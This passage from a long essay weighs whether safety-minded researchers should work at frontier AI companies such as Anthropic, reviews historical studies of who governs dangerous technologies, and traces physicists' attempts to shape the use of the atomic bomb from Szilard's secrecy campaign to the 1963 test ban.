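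Employees also lend a company some of their reputation. Carlsmith worried that taking the job would signal more approval of Anthropic than he felt, and so lead people to trust it too much. He published his disagreements with the company partly to prevent this. But he also wrote that he wouldn't feel obliged to speak out whenever Anthropic did something he disagreed with. And few people who learn that someone known for warning about AI risk has joined the company will read several thousand words of qualifications.

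Safety-minded people also bring skills that can speed up AI development, and a company's reputation for safety can help it hire them. Zarkesh joined Anthropic largely out of a belief that its founders sincerely wanted to avoid harm. Zarkesh first researched how to train models to use computers and then ran research infrastructure, and both kinds of work mainly make AI more capable.

A promise of influence can have the same effect. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Vendrov (2026) recalls telling a co-founder in 2022 that governments would do nothing about AI until far too late. The co-founder replied that serious people in Washington were watching closely, that he spoke to them regularly, and that they trusted him. Vendrov, who reconstructed the conversation from memory, says in retrospect that this was when he decided to join, though the co-founder had described only his own access to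 officials.

However, Vendrov had been leaning towards a two-month contract with OpenAI, and Coxon came to Anthropic from there. Dylan Scandinaro, a safety researcher, moved the other way, leaving Anthropic in February 2026 to become OpenAI's head of preparedness, VKTR reports. When a careful company hires people who would otherwise have worked for a rival, it mostly moves talent within the race, but it adds talent when it attracts people who would have stayed out, as Carlsmith might have done. He came from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation where he had spent almost seven years studying the risks of AI.

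A company's leaders could also do good by using its standing to warn people, but Soares thinks they often soften the message. He writes that in September the television interviewer Anderson Cooper asked Dario Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. By Soares's account, Amodei instead insisted that Coxon had not mainly been worried about Anthropic, which Coxon denied almost at once. Amodei came closest to answering when he said the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". Coxon had similarly written that many executives and senior researchers phrase their concerns to sound sensible in the press, but that he heard the same people express fear in private.

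CA23 calls Anthropic's strategy deeply flawed, but says in its favour that it has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices and that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy.

### Why a need to lead makes cooperation harder

Zarkesh's most original argument is that Anthropic has an incentive to keep thinking badly of its rivals. The company justifies pushing the frontier largely by saying that it cannot trust others to lead, so if its staff came to think better of OpenAI, they would find their own acceleration harder to defend. Zarkesh believes that Anthropic's dogmatic and hawkish views of its competitors and China have already hampered cooperation at home and abroad.

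AI companies would have to trust each other to slow down together. Outside inspectors would help, but any agreement would leave ambiguities, and each company would have to believe that the others were trying to keep to its spirit. Zarkesh's test case is OpenAI's decision to publish its models' perplexity losses, which measure how well a model predicts text and are normally among a lab's most closely guarded secrets. OpenAI had no assurance that anyone else would do the same. Zarkesh calls the disclosure an olive branch and fears that Anthropic will find good reasons to refuse it.

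Zarkesh concedes that the measure is a poor guide to how much harm a model can do, and that OpenAI may prefer it because it suits OpenAI's competitive position. Distrust may also be justified. But Coxon, who worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, told Axios that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pushing ahead. If Zarkesh is right, the strategy of building in order to steer is weakest in the negotiation where a leading company's influence would matter most. Anthropic could do much to disprove this by publishing comparable figures, or by accepting a limit that held it back more than it held back OpenAI.

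### The argument from motivated reasoning

Motivated reasoning means believing something because one wants or needs it to be true. Bengio says he did this for years, telling himself that any catastrophic risks from AI were remote and that others would find solutions in time. He could no longer keep this up after ChatGPT came out. In January he had described something similar in companies, telling Fortune (2026) that firms such as OpenAI and Anthropic believe they must stay at the frontier to do any good, and that competition shapes how they see themselves. Zarkesh found it deeply unsettling to consider that work that had been a source of pride might have made the world worse, and recognised the extent of the bias only after leaving.

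These accounts explain how insiders could be wrong, but they don't show that insiders are wrong. An engineer with a fortune in company shares may believe the company does good because she owns the shares, and her belief may still be true. Testing it requires looking at what the company has done.

Bengio's mistake was to play down the danger, which Hubinger and Marks openly acknowledge. If they are deceiving themselves, it must be about something narrower, such as whether their own work helps. That mistake is harder to notice, because it is rarely clear what difference one person made.

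People who have left have motives too. They have given up money, status or friends, and want to believe that it was worth it. Bengio's letter is also a recruiting appeal for LawZero, to which Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million. Benton concluded that the world needs independent assessment of AI companies and was about to start work for an organisation that provides it. Zarkesh spent three months talking to people at other labs, AI safety researchers and journalists, and may have picked up their biases in place of Anthropic's. Coxon resigned two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, which is good evidence that he is sincere, though he still holds shares in OpenAI.

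But the two sides may not be equally biased. In September Nolan reported that Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Few people who leave can expect a comparable reward for believing they were right to go, so it is reasonable to discount the insiders' judgement of their own company somewhat more.

A researcher can guard against this by writing down, before taking a job, what would be a reason to leave. Carlsmith did some of this. He had published his main views on AI before joining, and he said that being unable to write as he wished would be a strong reason to leave. He would not promise to keep all his views, since his colleagues might be right about some things. Readers of his post asked for the same kind of test for Anthropic itself when they asked what conditions would make it right for the company to drop out.

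### If a less careful person takes the job

According to Benton, many safety researchers feel trapped because they believe that less conscientious people will take their place if they stop, and that they may take part in enormous harm if they continue. Companies make a similar argument when they say that a less careful rival would lead if they stopped. The argument is often weaker than it sounds when one employee makes it, because it then depends on who would take that person's job.

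Being easy to replace is a reason for a safety researcher to feel free to leave a frontier lab. Suppose the researcher lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.05 percentage points and a replacement would lower it by 0.03. Leaving then raises the chance by 0.02 points. If the researcher could lower it by more than that at METR, in government or at a university, leaving reduces the risk overall. If the replacement would be just as good, leaving adds no risk, and any useful work elsewhere is a gain.

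The objection is strong when three conditions hold. The job must leave room for judgement, such as deciding whether a worrying test result should delay a release. The next candidate must be clearly less careful or less able. And the researcher must have nothing nearly as useful to do elsewhere. The objection is weak for pretraining work such as Coxon's, because a more conscientious person in that job still produces a more capable model.

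If a safety-minded researcher turns down a safety job at Anthropic, it may well go to another worried researcher, since many already want to work there. The non-profit or government office which that person leaves then bears the loss. For much the same reason, Carlsmith accepts that safety-minded people should think hard about where they are most useful.

Another weakness in the objection is that a resignation can do more than leave a post empty. Coxon's resignation led two senior colleagues to confirm his warning publicly and drew lawmakers' attention, and his successor's work at Anthropic would not undo that. But it had this effect partly because it was a surprise, and a tenth resignation letter would probably get much less attention.

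Bengio, however, addressed his letter to everyone he had trained or who had trained on his work, and companies could not replace so many people as easily as one. If they all left, the companies would become less careful but might build more slowly. Whether the delay would make up for the lost care depends on who used the extra time, and Bengio himself does not expect governments to regulate AI soon enough.

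## The case that influence comes from holding a decision, whoever builds

Some writers think influence over a technology's use comes from holding the decision about it, or from controlling a bottleneck that decision-makers cannot get around. In their view, building the technology is neither necessary nor sufficient for influence. They therefore doubt an assumption shared by people who urge safety-minded researchers to build AI and people who urge them to leave, that taking part in the building matters a great deal. They disagree with each other about where this power usually lies and how a worried researcher could get any of it.

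### Becoming the decision-maker

Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis stated this view most bluntly in 2021, when they studied scientists' attempts to influence nuclear policy and concluded that only the decision-maker reliably affects the decision. The physicist Niels Bohr's experience fits their conclusion, because his access to Winston Churchill had no effect on the decision. Bohr met Churchill and proposed a way to avoid a nuclear arms race, but Churchill angrily rejected it, as CERN Courier relates. In September 1944, Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt signed a memorandum turning the proposal down.

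Lauro Langosco draws a weaker lesson from Burja and Lerangis's study: building a technology does not by itself give scientists much influence over its use. If Burja and Lerangis are right, a worried researcher choosing a career should try to become the official or executive who decides how the technology is used. If only the weaker lesson holds, advice, campaigning and technical work may still help, but the researcher has to plan for influence separately instead of expecting it to come with the job.

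The advice to become the decision-maker is also hard to follow. Leo Szilard, the physicist who first conceived of the nuclear chain reaction, hoped to train a class of wise leaders. Palladium's *Leo Szilard’s Failed Quest to Build a Ruling Class* (2021), which Lerangis wrote from the same research, describes his failed plan for a society called the Bund (German for "league"), which would have selected gifted and benevolent teenagers and taught them to work together on humanity's biggest problems.

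### Bargaining with the public

The historians Marc Aidinoff and David Kaiser emphasize public institutions more than individual leaders. In *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, they argue that self-policing by experts "is never enough to sustain an innovation ecosystem worthy of public trust". In their account, responsible rules for recombinant DNA came only after long bargaining between scientists and other citizens, as in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where the threat of a complete ban backed the residents' side.

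Part of this thesis is a value judgement. Someone who thinks that only public consent makes rules worthy of trust will find experts' private rules inadequate however many accidents they prevent. But Aidinoff and Kaiser also make a factual claim, that researchers' voluntary moratoria have rarely, if ever, been sufficient, especially once a technology has left the laboratory. The reason they give is that scientists have never been good at predicting how society will respond to their inventions. Nuclear physicists, for instance, did not foresee the Cold War's system of secrecy. But lay people may be no better at prediction, so this argument supports reviewing rules regularly, which Aidinoff and Kaiser also recommend, more than it supports any particular mix of people on the first committee.

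The polygraph is a useful case for the question of who decides how a technology is used. John Larson, a physiology student and police officer, built a version in 1921 that recorded blood pressure continuously, and soon tried it on a theft at a boarding house with 90 residents. Journalists called it the "lie detector", to Larson's chagrin. After a murder trial in 1922, a federal court held that scientific evidence was admissible only if scientists generally accepted the methods behind it, and the polygraph failed that test. Employers were not bound by this rule. In 1983 the US Office of Technology Assessment found only limited evidence that polygraph testing was valid, yet it estimated that employers outside the federal government were giving more than a million tests a year for hiring.

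Scientists had much the same objection to the machine's use in court and by employers. The objection influenced judges because they had made scientific opinion a condition of admitting evidence, but it did little to restrain employers because each could decide alone whether to use the machine. Aidinoff and Kaiser see facial recognition following a similar path in the United States, where police forces can buy the software without regulation or oversight.

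### Agreement and physical control

Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, looks at what there is to control. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, compares four technologies and argues that control depends on lasting agreement about norms, on cooperation between government and private developers, and on physical things that somebody can monitor. Secrecy and intellectual property rights are often necessary too, but he thinks knowledge and software are far harder to control than uranium or laboratory samples. He describes the technologies as follows:

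| Technology | Does it carry risks to safety or security? | Does it have both civilian and military uses? | Is it hard for newcomers to compete in developing it? | Does it depend on physical things that somebody can control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The internet | No | Yes | Less and less | Yes |
| Encryption | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Genetic engineering | Yes | No | No | Yes |

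The entries for genetic engineering describe the policies of the 1970s, and Vermeer warns that threats and biotechnology have both changed since then. Encryption, the only one of the four without controllable physical assets, is also the one he treats as a cautionary tale, because US export controls could not stop the algorithms from spreading. But encryption also differed in that its controls set national security against the interests of American software companies. With only four cases, it is hard to tell which difference mattered more. Physical control is also not enough on its own. Editing human embryos requires embryos, clinics and patients, all of which governments regulate, yet a Chinese scientist announced the birth of gene-edited babies in 2018.

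For AI, the obvious physical asset is the advanced chip. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes several proposals to govern the chip supply much as governments control the material for nuclear weapons. Vermeer cautions that such controls may stop working if people can eventually make dangerous models on general-purpose hardware.

Researchers still matter in Vermeer's account, but mainly as a community. Bodies such as the US National Academies could write guidelines for genetic engineering because researchers already shared the norms behind them. He expects a moratorium without such agreement to fail, and cites the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, which even many of its signatories ignored.

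### When makers govern themselves

In *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* (2021), Jia Yuan Loke, then a summer fellow at the Center on Long-Term Risk, asked when private actors restrain a dangerous technology with little government involvement. Loke collected 20 possible cases, spent an hour or two on each, scored them for similarity to AI development and selected six for the final list. Loke judged two the most successful: physicists' attempt in 1939 and 1940 to keep nuclear research from Germany, and the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA.

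Loke found five conditions that seem to make such efforts more likely: the risk is easy to see, the government looks ready to step in if nobody else acts, the field is small, gatekeepers such as journals or large customers support the effort, and some respected scientists support it too. The most successful efforts had all or nearly all of these, though Szilard and his colleagues acted without any threat of regulation.

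Several of these conditions are outside the builders' control. Companies that make synthetic DNA, for example, agreed on standards for screening orders and customers. Four of them controlled 80 per cent of the market, which made agreement easier, and large pharmaceutical companies pressed them to screen. The drug companies could press them because they were important customers, whether or not they knew how to make synthetic DNA.

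Governments usually made the makers' rules official later, but the rules did not always become stronger when a public body took over the decision. For example, the US health department's document on synthetic DNA was weaker than either of the private standards, which Loke found strange.

Loke's findings are also in tension with those of Aidinoff and Kaiser. Loke suggests acting early, while the field is still small, because a small group of specialists can agree quickly. Aidinoff and Kaiser want many more people involved, which makes agreement slower. Both could be right if small groups are good at starting restraint and larger ones are good at making it last.

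### Whether the claim is more than a definition

"Be the decision-maker" is nearly true by definition. If the decision-maker is whoever settles the outcome, nobody else can settle it, so no event could count against the claim. When a physicist persuades a president, a defender of the claim can say that the president decided or, if the president had no real choice, that the physicist was the true decision-maker.

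The claim that influence comes from having the power to decide can be tested if historians first identify the decision-maker by something other than the outcome, such as a law, an office or a majority of votes. They can then compare what the decision-maker intended beforehand with what happened, and look for advisers, engineers or protesters who changed the result. If outsiders often changed it, the claim is false. If they did so only when the decision-maker was undecided or indifferent, the claim is roughly true.

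Even then, advisers blur the line between advising and deciding. *The Uses and Limitations of Science Advisors* argues that governments have found it impossible to separate the two roles cleanly, and that senior officials have repeatedly asked science advisers to help make policy as well as give technical judgements. If an official must approve any drug that is "safe enough", and an adviser says how many deaths that phrase allows, the adviser has made much of the decision even though the official signs the approval. The same work describes an encouraging example, a presidential advisory committee's report on the dangers of pesticides, and then gives four chapters of more disillusioning ones.

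A builder can also take a decision away from everyone. Once cryptographers had published strong encryption methods, no official could effectively decide who would have them. The cryptographers affected use without holding any office, though they could not take the methods back. Engineers sometimes hold the decision themselves. Vermeer notes that the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards, once refused a US government request to change its protocols to make lawful access to communications easier. More generally, many of the levers that *Existential Risk and Science Governance* describes involve scientists' self-governance in some way.

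Even if building is neither necessary nor sufficient for influence, it may still be the best way to get some. Suppose that 5 of every 100 worried people who found AI companies end up holding an important decision, compared with 2 of every 100 who go into government. Most founders would fail and some officials would succeed, but founding a company would still give better odds. Amodei could accept nearly everything these writers say and reply that he started a company to hold decisions. The writers would then need to show that builders' odds are worse than other people's, or that the harm building does outweighs its advantage.

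### Cases chosen with AI in mind

Many of the people who chose the historical cases were already thinking about AI, which weakens the evidence in a way that closer reading of each case can't fix. Vermeer says he picked his four technologies mainly because influential people were already proposing to copy the way governments or engineers had handled them, and also because they differ from one another. *The Asilomar Conference*, a detailed case study, looks for features of the conference that bear on contemporary risks, "especially those from AI". All 43 works that Hatz reviewed are mainly about the risks or governance of AI, and draw on nuclear technology and its history for lessons.

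Loke's scoring shows how such choices can tilt results. A case scored higher if private actors led it with little government involvement, and that criterion counted twice as much as whether the risk fell on third parties. This is reasonable for a study of self-governance, but it leaves out many technologies that governments controlled from the start. Loke also studied only attempts to restrain a technology. If other small fields had visible risks and respected scientists but nobody attempted restraint, the five conditions matter less than they seem to. Loke calls the ratings highly subjective and is unsure how far the findings generalise.

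Famous cases are also likely to be dramatic. Probably no one has written a biography of an engineer who quietly persuaded a manufacturer in 1930 to add a safety valve that became standard. Vermeer's four technologies do not include civil aviation, where engineers' protections have lasted for decades, and Loke dropped an early aviation case because there was too little information about it. If quiet successes like these are common, the usual examples make builders look less influential than they are, though quiet failures would be just as easy to miss.

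Asilomar can also support opposite conclusions. Vermeer takes it as evidence that a scientific community with shared norms can write rules that work, while Aidinoff and Kaiser think the scientists played a small part in those rules.

Hatz defends the use of nuclear history by arguing that an analogy can be useful even when two technologies differ greatly. It can give people concepts for describing rivalry between states, serve as a warning about policies that failed, and make it possible to discuss ambitious proposals. Those are good reasons to keep studying the atomic bomb. But although a handful of famous cases can show how particular scientists won or lost a decision, they are not enough to estimate how often builders gain influence.

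### Where the three views part

People who favour building, people who favour leaving or never joining, and people who look first at who holds the decision would expect different answers to five questions:

- Do decision-makers consult builders about use? Those who favour building expect governments and rivals to listen mainly to developers at the frontier. Their critics expect builders to be heard until their advice becomes expensive. Burja and Lerangis would expect consultation to change little, so it matters whether it came before the decision-maker had settled on a course.
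- Do builders' rules last? Anthropic's founders hope that competitors will copy good practices and that governments will then require them. The critics expect competition to wear the rules down. Aidinoff and Kaiser expect rules to last only if people outside the field helped to make them and somebody reviews them regularly.
- Which technical choices bind other people? A builder may be able to put a protection into a standard, a patent licence or a published method. Vermeer's argument implies that restrictions on knowledge and software will leak, while control over scarce materials or machines can hold.
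- Does taking part speed the race? The critics say it does, while Amodei accepts that a leading company accelerates the field but thinks its influence is worth it. A model by Stafford and colleagues, which Hatz summarises, suggests that investment in safety can raise the risk by encouraging developers to deploy less mature systems sooner. There may not even be a race. *Are you really in a race?* argues that scientists twice joined American weapons sprints, for the atomic bomb and then for long-range missiles, because they wrongly believed that a totalitarian rival was in the race too.
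- Can companies bind themselves? Anthropic's defenders point to its published commitments, and its critics to the commitment to pause that it removed. If the executives who made a promise can also cancel it, they still hold the decision. Loke's cases suggest that promises are more likely where there are few companies, where large customers want restraint, and where a government seems ready to act if the companies do not.

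## Did building the atomic bomb give physicists a say in its use?

Leo Szilard tried to control nuclear weapons before anyone knew how to make one. In 1933, as a refugee in London, he realised that if a neutron hitting an atomic nucleus released two more neutrons, those could hit other nuclei and start a chain reaction powerful enough for a bomb. He patented the idea in 1934 and later had the British government keep the patent secret. In Katja Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, said he thought Szilard hoped the patent would interest British officials enough that they would pay for research. They didn't pay, and they had some reason not to, because no physicist yet knew of a reaction that behaved as the patent required.

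### Szilard's secrecy campaign, 1939–40

In December 1938 chemists in Berlin discovered such a reaction when they split uranium atoms with neutrons, a process called fission. Szilard, by then in New York, wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to share their results privately rather than publish them. He had no job and no authority over anyone, so he had to persuade them. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, thought a bomb unlikely and answered "Nuts!", as Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret*.

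In March 1939 Fermi, Szilard and others at Columbia found that fission does release neutrons. Fermi still disliked secrecy, but when Szilard and the physicist Edward Teller outvoted him, he agreed to delay publishing their papers. Two prominent British physicists promised support, a group in Washington agreed to hold back future papers, and the editor of the main American physics journal joined the scheme. The main group that had not yet joined was Frédéric Joliot-Curie's in Paris.

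Joliot-Curie refused in early April. According to Weart, he believed in open science and doubted that everyone would keep to the pact. As far as he knew, only two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group were promoting it. If others published first, his team might lose credit and the money it needed to develop nuclear power. A news report had also wrongly suggested that Americans had announced his team's main result. Weart thinks the French might have taken the plan more seriously if Fermi or Niels Bohr had written to them about it.

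On 22 April the Paris team published its estimate that each fission released between three and four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5), enough for a chain reaction. The paper prompted physicists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments, which began to support research, and it may have had the same effect in the Soviet Union. Szilard had persuaded nearly everyone he needed, but the agreement failed because one capable group stayed outside it.

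Szilard had more success in 1940. He withheld his own paper on nuclear reactors. At his urging, the Columbia group's administrative head asked a furious Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons and so could be used in a reactor. German physicists got this measurement wrong, gave up on carbon and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Szilard also persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to hold back a paper that, unknown to Turner, described the easiest route to a bomb, through the element now called plutonium. That summer Gregory Breit, a physicist at Wisconsin, got journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. Physicists ran this censorship entirely by themselves. Szilard had asked the government's uranium committee to organise it, but an admiral suggested that the scientists do so.

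It is less clear how much the secrecy mattered. Ord (2022) points out in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that Soviet physicists published accurate measurements for carbon in a prominent journal and that the Germans apparently didn't notice. *New report*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's summary of a longer study of Szilard by Grace, concludes that his efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation. But this may have made little difference, because Germany fell far behind for unrelated reasons.

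The halt in publication also gave the Soviets a clue. Georgy Flerov, a physicist serving as a lieutenant in the Red Army, noticed that articles on nuclear subjects had vanished from foreign journals, according to a profile by Scientific Russia. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb, and in 1942 he wrote to Stalin urging the Soviet Union to build one. Soviet leaders had other evidence, since a spy had sent them a summary of Britain's atomic research in September 1941. Ord doubts that the Americans could realistically have kept their secrets without leaving the clue Flerov noticed.

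### The Einstein letter and the decision to build

In August 1939, Szilard got Albert Einstein to sign a letter telling President Franklin Roosevelt that a bomb might be possible. Roosevelt responded by setting up an Advisory Committee on Uranium, which paid for modest experiments to find out whether reactors or bombs were feasible. Grace found that the committee does not appear to have caused the later acceleration of the work, although popular histories often treat the letter as the start of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb. Wellerstein told Grace that a similar committee would probably have formed elsewhere in the government without the letter.

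The push to build the bomb came from Britain. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists, calculated that a bomb might need only a pound or two of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that splits most easily. Their estimate was too low, but other physicists had assumed it would take tons. A British committee concluded in 1941 that a bomb was practical and sent its findings, the MAUD report, to Washington, where the chairman of the American uranium committee filed them away. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist working in Britain, flew over to find out why nobody had replied. He convinced the American physicist Ernest Lawrence, and both men pressed the case in Washington.

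Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran the government's wartime research, then took control. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, he and the chemist James Conant added Fermi and others to the committee and ordered a new review, partly to check the British results. By Ord's figures, the United States spent about $15 million on the work in its first three years and $1.8 billion in the next three.

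Physicists had a large effect on the decision to build the bomb because governments needed experts to tell them it would work. Einstein's letter accounts for little of that effect. But American scientists lost any official say over the bomb's use at about the time they persuaded their government to build it. When Bush took the British findings to Roosevelt, he mentioned that British scientists also advised on how to use the weapon. Roosevelt decided that American scientists would not, and gave the subject to a small group of senior officials. Bush told the scientists not to discuss or suggest policy.

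### Bohr's meetings and Rotblat's departure

Bohr wanted the United States and Britain to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it, and to begin negotiating international control, under which all countries would submit their atomic work to common rules. He bypassed the people running the project and appealed directly to Churchill in May 1944, without success, and then to Roosevelt in August.

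Bohr met both Roosevelt and Churchill, but neither accepted his proposal. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, write that Bohr left the meeting with Roosevelt believing he had made an impression, when he had done little except make the president wonder whether he was a security risk. Roosevelt was known for not disagreeing with people to their faces. Ord writes instead that Bohr convinced Roosevelt, who sent him on to persuade Churchill. The dates count against this version, since Bohr had already seen Churchill three months before he met Roosevelt, and Roosevelt joined Churchill in turning the proposal down a few weeks after that meeting.

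Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the British team at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, because he feared Hitler would get one first. Late in 1944 he learned that Germany had no serious bomb project, and he resigned. He was the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project for this reason, although others at Los Alamos could have learned the same thing. He kept his reasons to himself under threat of deportation.

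Rotblat's departure therefore removed one physicist from a project that employed thousands of scientists, and it gave the others no argument to consider. A public resignation might have started a debate, but wartime secrecy ruled that out. If many of the physicists at Los Alamos had left with him, the army would have struggled to replace them, because they had not yet solved the hardest problems of the plutonium bomb. In practice, the physicists could have blocked the bomb only by acting together, and they never tried.

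### The Franck Report and the Scientific Panel

The main debate about using the bomb began at the University of Chicago. By 1945 the laboratory there had largely solved its own problems, as CERN Courier notes, and its scientists had time to think about the post-war world. This also meant the project needed them less. Szilard was the laboratory's chief physicist and had helped build the first working reactor, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016). But by the time he objected to using the bomb, the army could finish it without him.

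*The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), sent to the government on 11 June, argued against a surprise attack on Japan. Its seven signatories, who included Szilard, argued that the United States could not keep its monopoly, because other countries knew the basic science and the Soviet Union probably had its own uranium. They also argued that having more bombs than an enemy would not make the country safe, because an enemy who expected to fall behind might strike first. They thought only an international agreement could offer real protection. Such an agreement would require trust, and a country that had secretly built the bomb and suddenly dropped it on a city would find it hard to persuade others that it wanted to abolish such weapons.

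They therefore proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before representatives of the United Nations. If Japan still refused to surrender, the United States could use the bomb with the approval of the United Nations and the American public. The Franck Report argued that even readers who thought an international agreement was impossible should want to delay the first explosion, because the arms race would begin in earnest the next morning and the United States would do better to build up its lead first. Franck and his colleagues expected other countries to need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

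Five days later, four better-placed physicists gave different advice. Arthur Compton, Lawrence, Fermi and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, formed the Scientific Panel of the Interim Committee, the group of officials and advisers considering how to use the bomb. *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945) said that their colleagues disagreed, with some wanting a demonstration and others wanting immediate military use to save American lives. The panel leaned towards the second group. It could suggest no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". It also said that scientists had no special competence in political, social or military questions.

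The physicists' disagreement left officials free to do what they already intended. Two weeks before the panel reported, the Interim Committee had recommended using the bomb without warning. The dissenters had to convince officials that this plan was a mistake, while officials needed only a few eminent physicists who did not object to it, and the panel gave them four. The panel also weakened every other physicist's claim to be heard on the subject by saying it had no special competence.

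Zaidi and Dafoe call the panel instrumental in determining how the bomb would be used. But the panel had advised telling the Soviet Union, France and China about the weapon before it was used and asking for their suggestions on cooperation. At the Potsdam conference in July, President Harry Truman told Stalin only that the United States had a new weapon of unusual power. Officials largely ignored the panel's advice unless it agreed with their own views, which suggests the panel had less effect than its position implied.

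### Szilard's petition

Szilard had already tried to reach Truman in person. The White House sent him to James Byrnes, soon to become secretary of state, who said that Congress would want to know what it had got for the two billion dollars spent on the bomb. On 17 July 1945 Szilard and 69 colleagues on the project signed a petition asking Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused to surrender after learning the terms in detail, and to consider the danger of an arms race before deciding.

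The petition never reached Truman. According to Ord, its main result was to encourage General Leslie Groves, the army officer who ran the project, to act against Szilard and dismiss many of the signatories. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki on 9 August. The Hiroshima bomb killed about 70,000 people at once, and its death toll reached about 140,000 within five months.

### Civilian control and the Baruch Plan

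Physicists had their clearest success soon after the bomb became public, when they could speak to Congress and the newspapers. In October 1945, the army's allies in Congress introduced the May-Johnson bill, which would have given the military a large role in domestic atomic energy. About thirty scientists went to Washington that autumn to lobby against it. Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill in December, and Truman signed it in August 1946 as the Atomic Energy Act, which put a civilian commission in charge.

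The physicists were also divided over the May-Johnson bill. Bush, Conant and Oppenheimer supported it, while most of the younger and less prominent atomic scientists opposed it. In 1945 a similar split had helped defeat the dissenters, because only officials could hear the arguments and they could choose which physicists to believe. In 1946 the dissenters could look for allies in Congress, where many liberals already wanted civilian control.

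Their victory lasted, in that civilians still run the American agency that makes nuclear weapons. But the Act also imposed strict secrecy, gave the armed forces a formal channel into the commission's work, and did nothing to limit the number of bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe report that the American and Soviet stockpiles together grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959. The fight over the domestic law also took up far more of the physicists' effort than studying the government's plans for international control, where they hoped to achieve much more.

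Physicists shaped the first detailed plan for international control of atomic energy. In early 1946 Oppenheimer taught the other members of a State Department advisory group how atomic energy worked, then wrote much of their proposal, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. It would have given a United Nations authority ownership of the world's uranium and control of every dangerous stage of production. Countries could still have run power stations, using fuel treated to make it hard to turn into bombs. Other scientists soon criticised the report for relying on this treatment, which later proved unworkable.

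Truman then appointed Bernard Baruch, a financier whom conservatives in Congress trusted, to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's proposals. He added swift punishment for violators, removed the Soviet veto over atomic matters, and required a survey of Soviet resources at the start, before the United States gave up anything comparable. In December 1946 ten members of the UN's atomic commission voted for the plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, in effect rejecting it. The physicists had written most of the original proposal, but they had no say over who presented it or what he changed.

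### The hydrogen bomb and Oppenheimer's clearance

After the Soviet test of 1949, Teller and Lawrence pressed for a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, which joins light nuclei and could be hundreds of times more powerful than the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. The Atomic Energy Commission consulted its General Advisory Committee, chaired by Oppenheimer. On 30 October all eight members present advised against a crash programme. Six of them thought that the United States should never build the weapon. The other two, Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted the United States to invite other countries to join it in pledging not to build one.

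Three of the five commissioners also opposed going ahead. But the decision belonged to Truman, and most of the military, many members of Congress and his secretaries of state and defence favoured building the bomb. He met his advisers for about seven minutes on 31 January 1950 and asked whether the Russians could build one. They said yes, and he announced that the work would continue. The United States tested a hydrogen device in November 1952.

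American restraint might not have prevented a Soviet hydrogen bomb. Soviet physicists were already working on one, and Andrei Sakharov, who helped design it, later wrote that Stalin would have taken American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness. Following the committee's advice might still have delayed the Soviet bomb by several years.

Oppenheimer's opposition to the hydrogen bomb later counted against him. The Atomic Energy Commission suspended his security clearance in December 1953 and, after a hearing at which Teller testified against him, voted 4 to 1 in June 1954 to revoke it. Most of the charges concerned his past links with communists, but they also included his resistance to the hydrogen bomb. Seeing the country's best-known physicist lose his clearance gave other advisers reason to be careful about what they opposed. The US energy secretary voided the decision in 2022, 55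 years after Oppenheimer's death.

### Pugwash and the test ban

Rotblat had more influence after he left the Manhattan Project. In 1957 he helped organise a meeting of 22 scientists from both sides of the Cold War in the Canadian village of Pugwash. The meetings that followed let American and Soviet scientists discuss arms control privately when their governments found it hard to talk. One subject was how to detect nuclear tests, which mattered because neither side would accept a ban that the other could secretly break.

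In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The Pugwash scientists deserve some of the credit, along with others who had publicised the dangers of radioactive fallout, but it is hard to say how much. The public was already alarmed by fallout, and the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened the American and Soviet governments into seeking an agreement. Physicists were divided again, and Teller testified against the treaty in the Senate.

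The treaty has lasted more than sixty years, but it left underground testing legal, and the United States carried out most of its tests after signing. France and China refused to join, and France kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did not stop any of the five countries from developing new weapons.

### Low standing or a hostile climate

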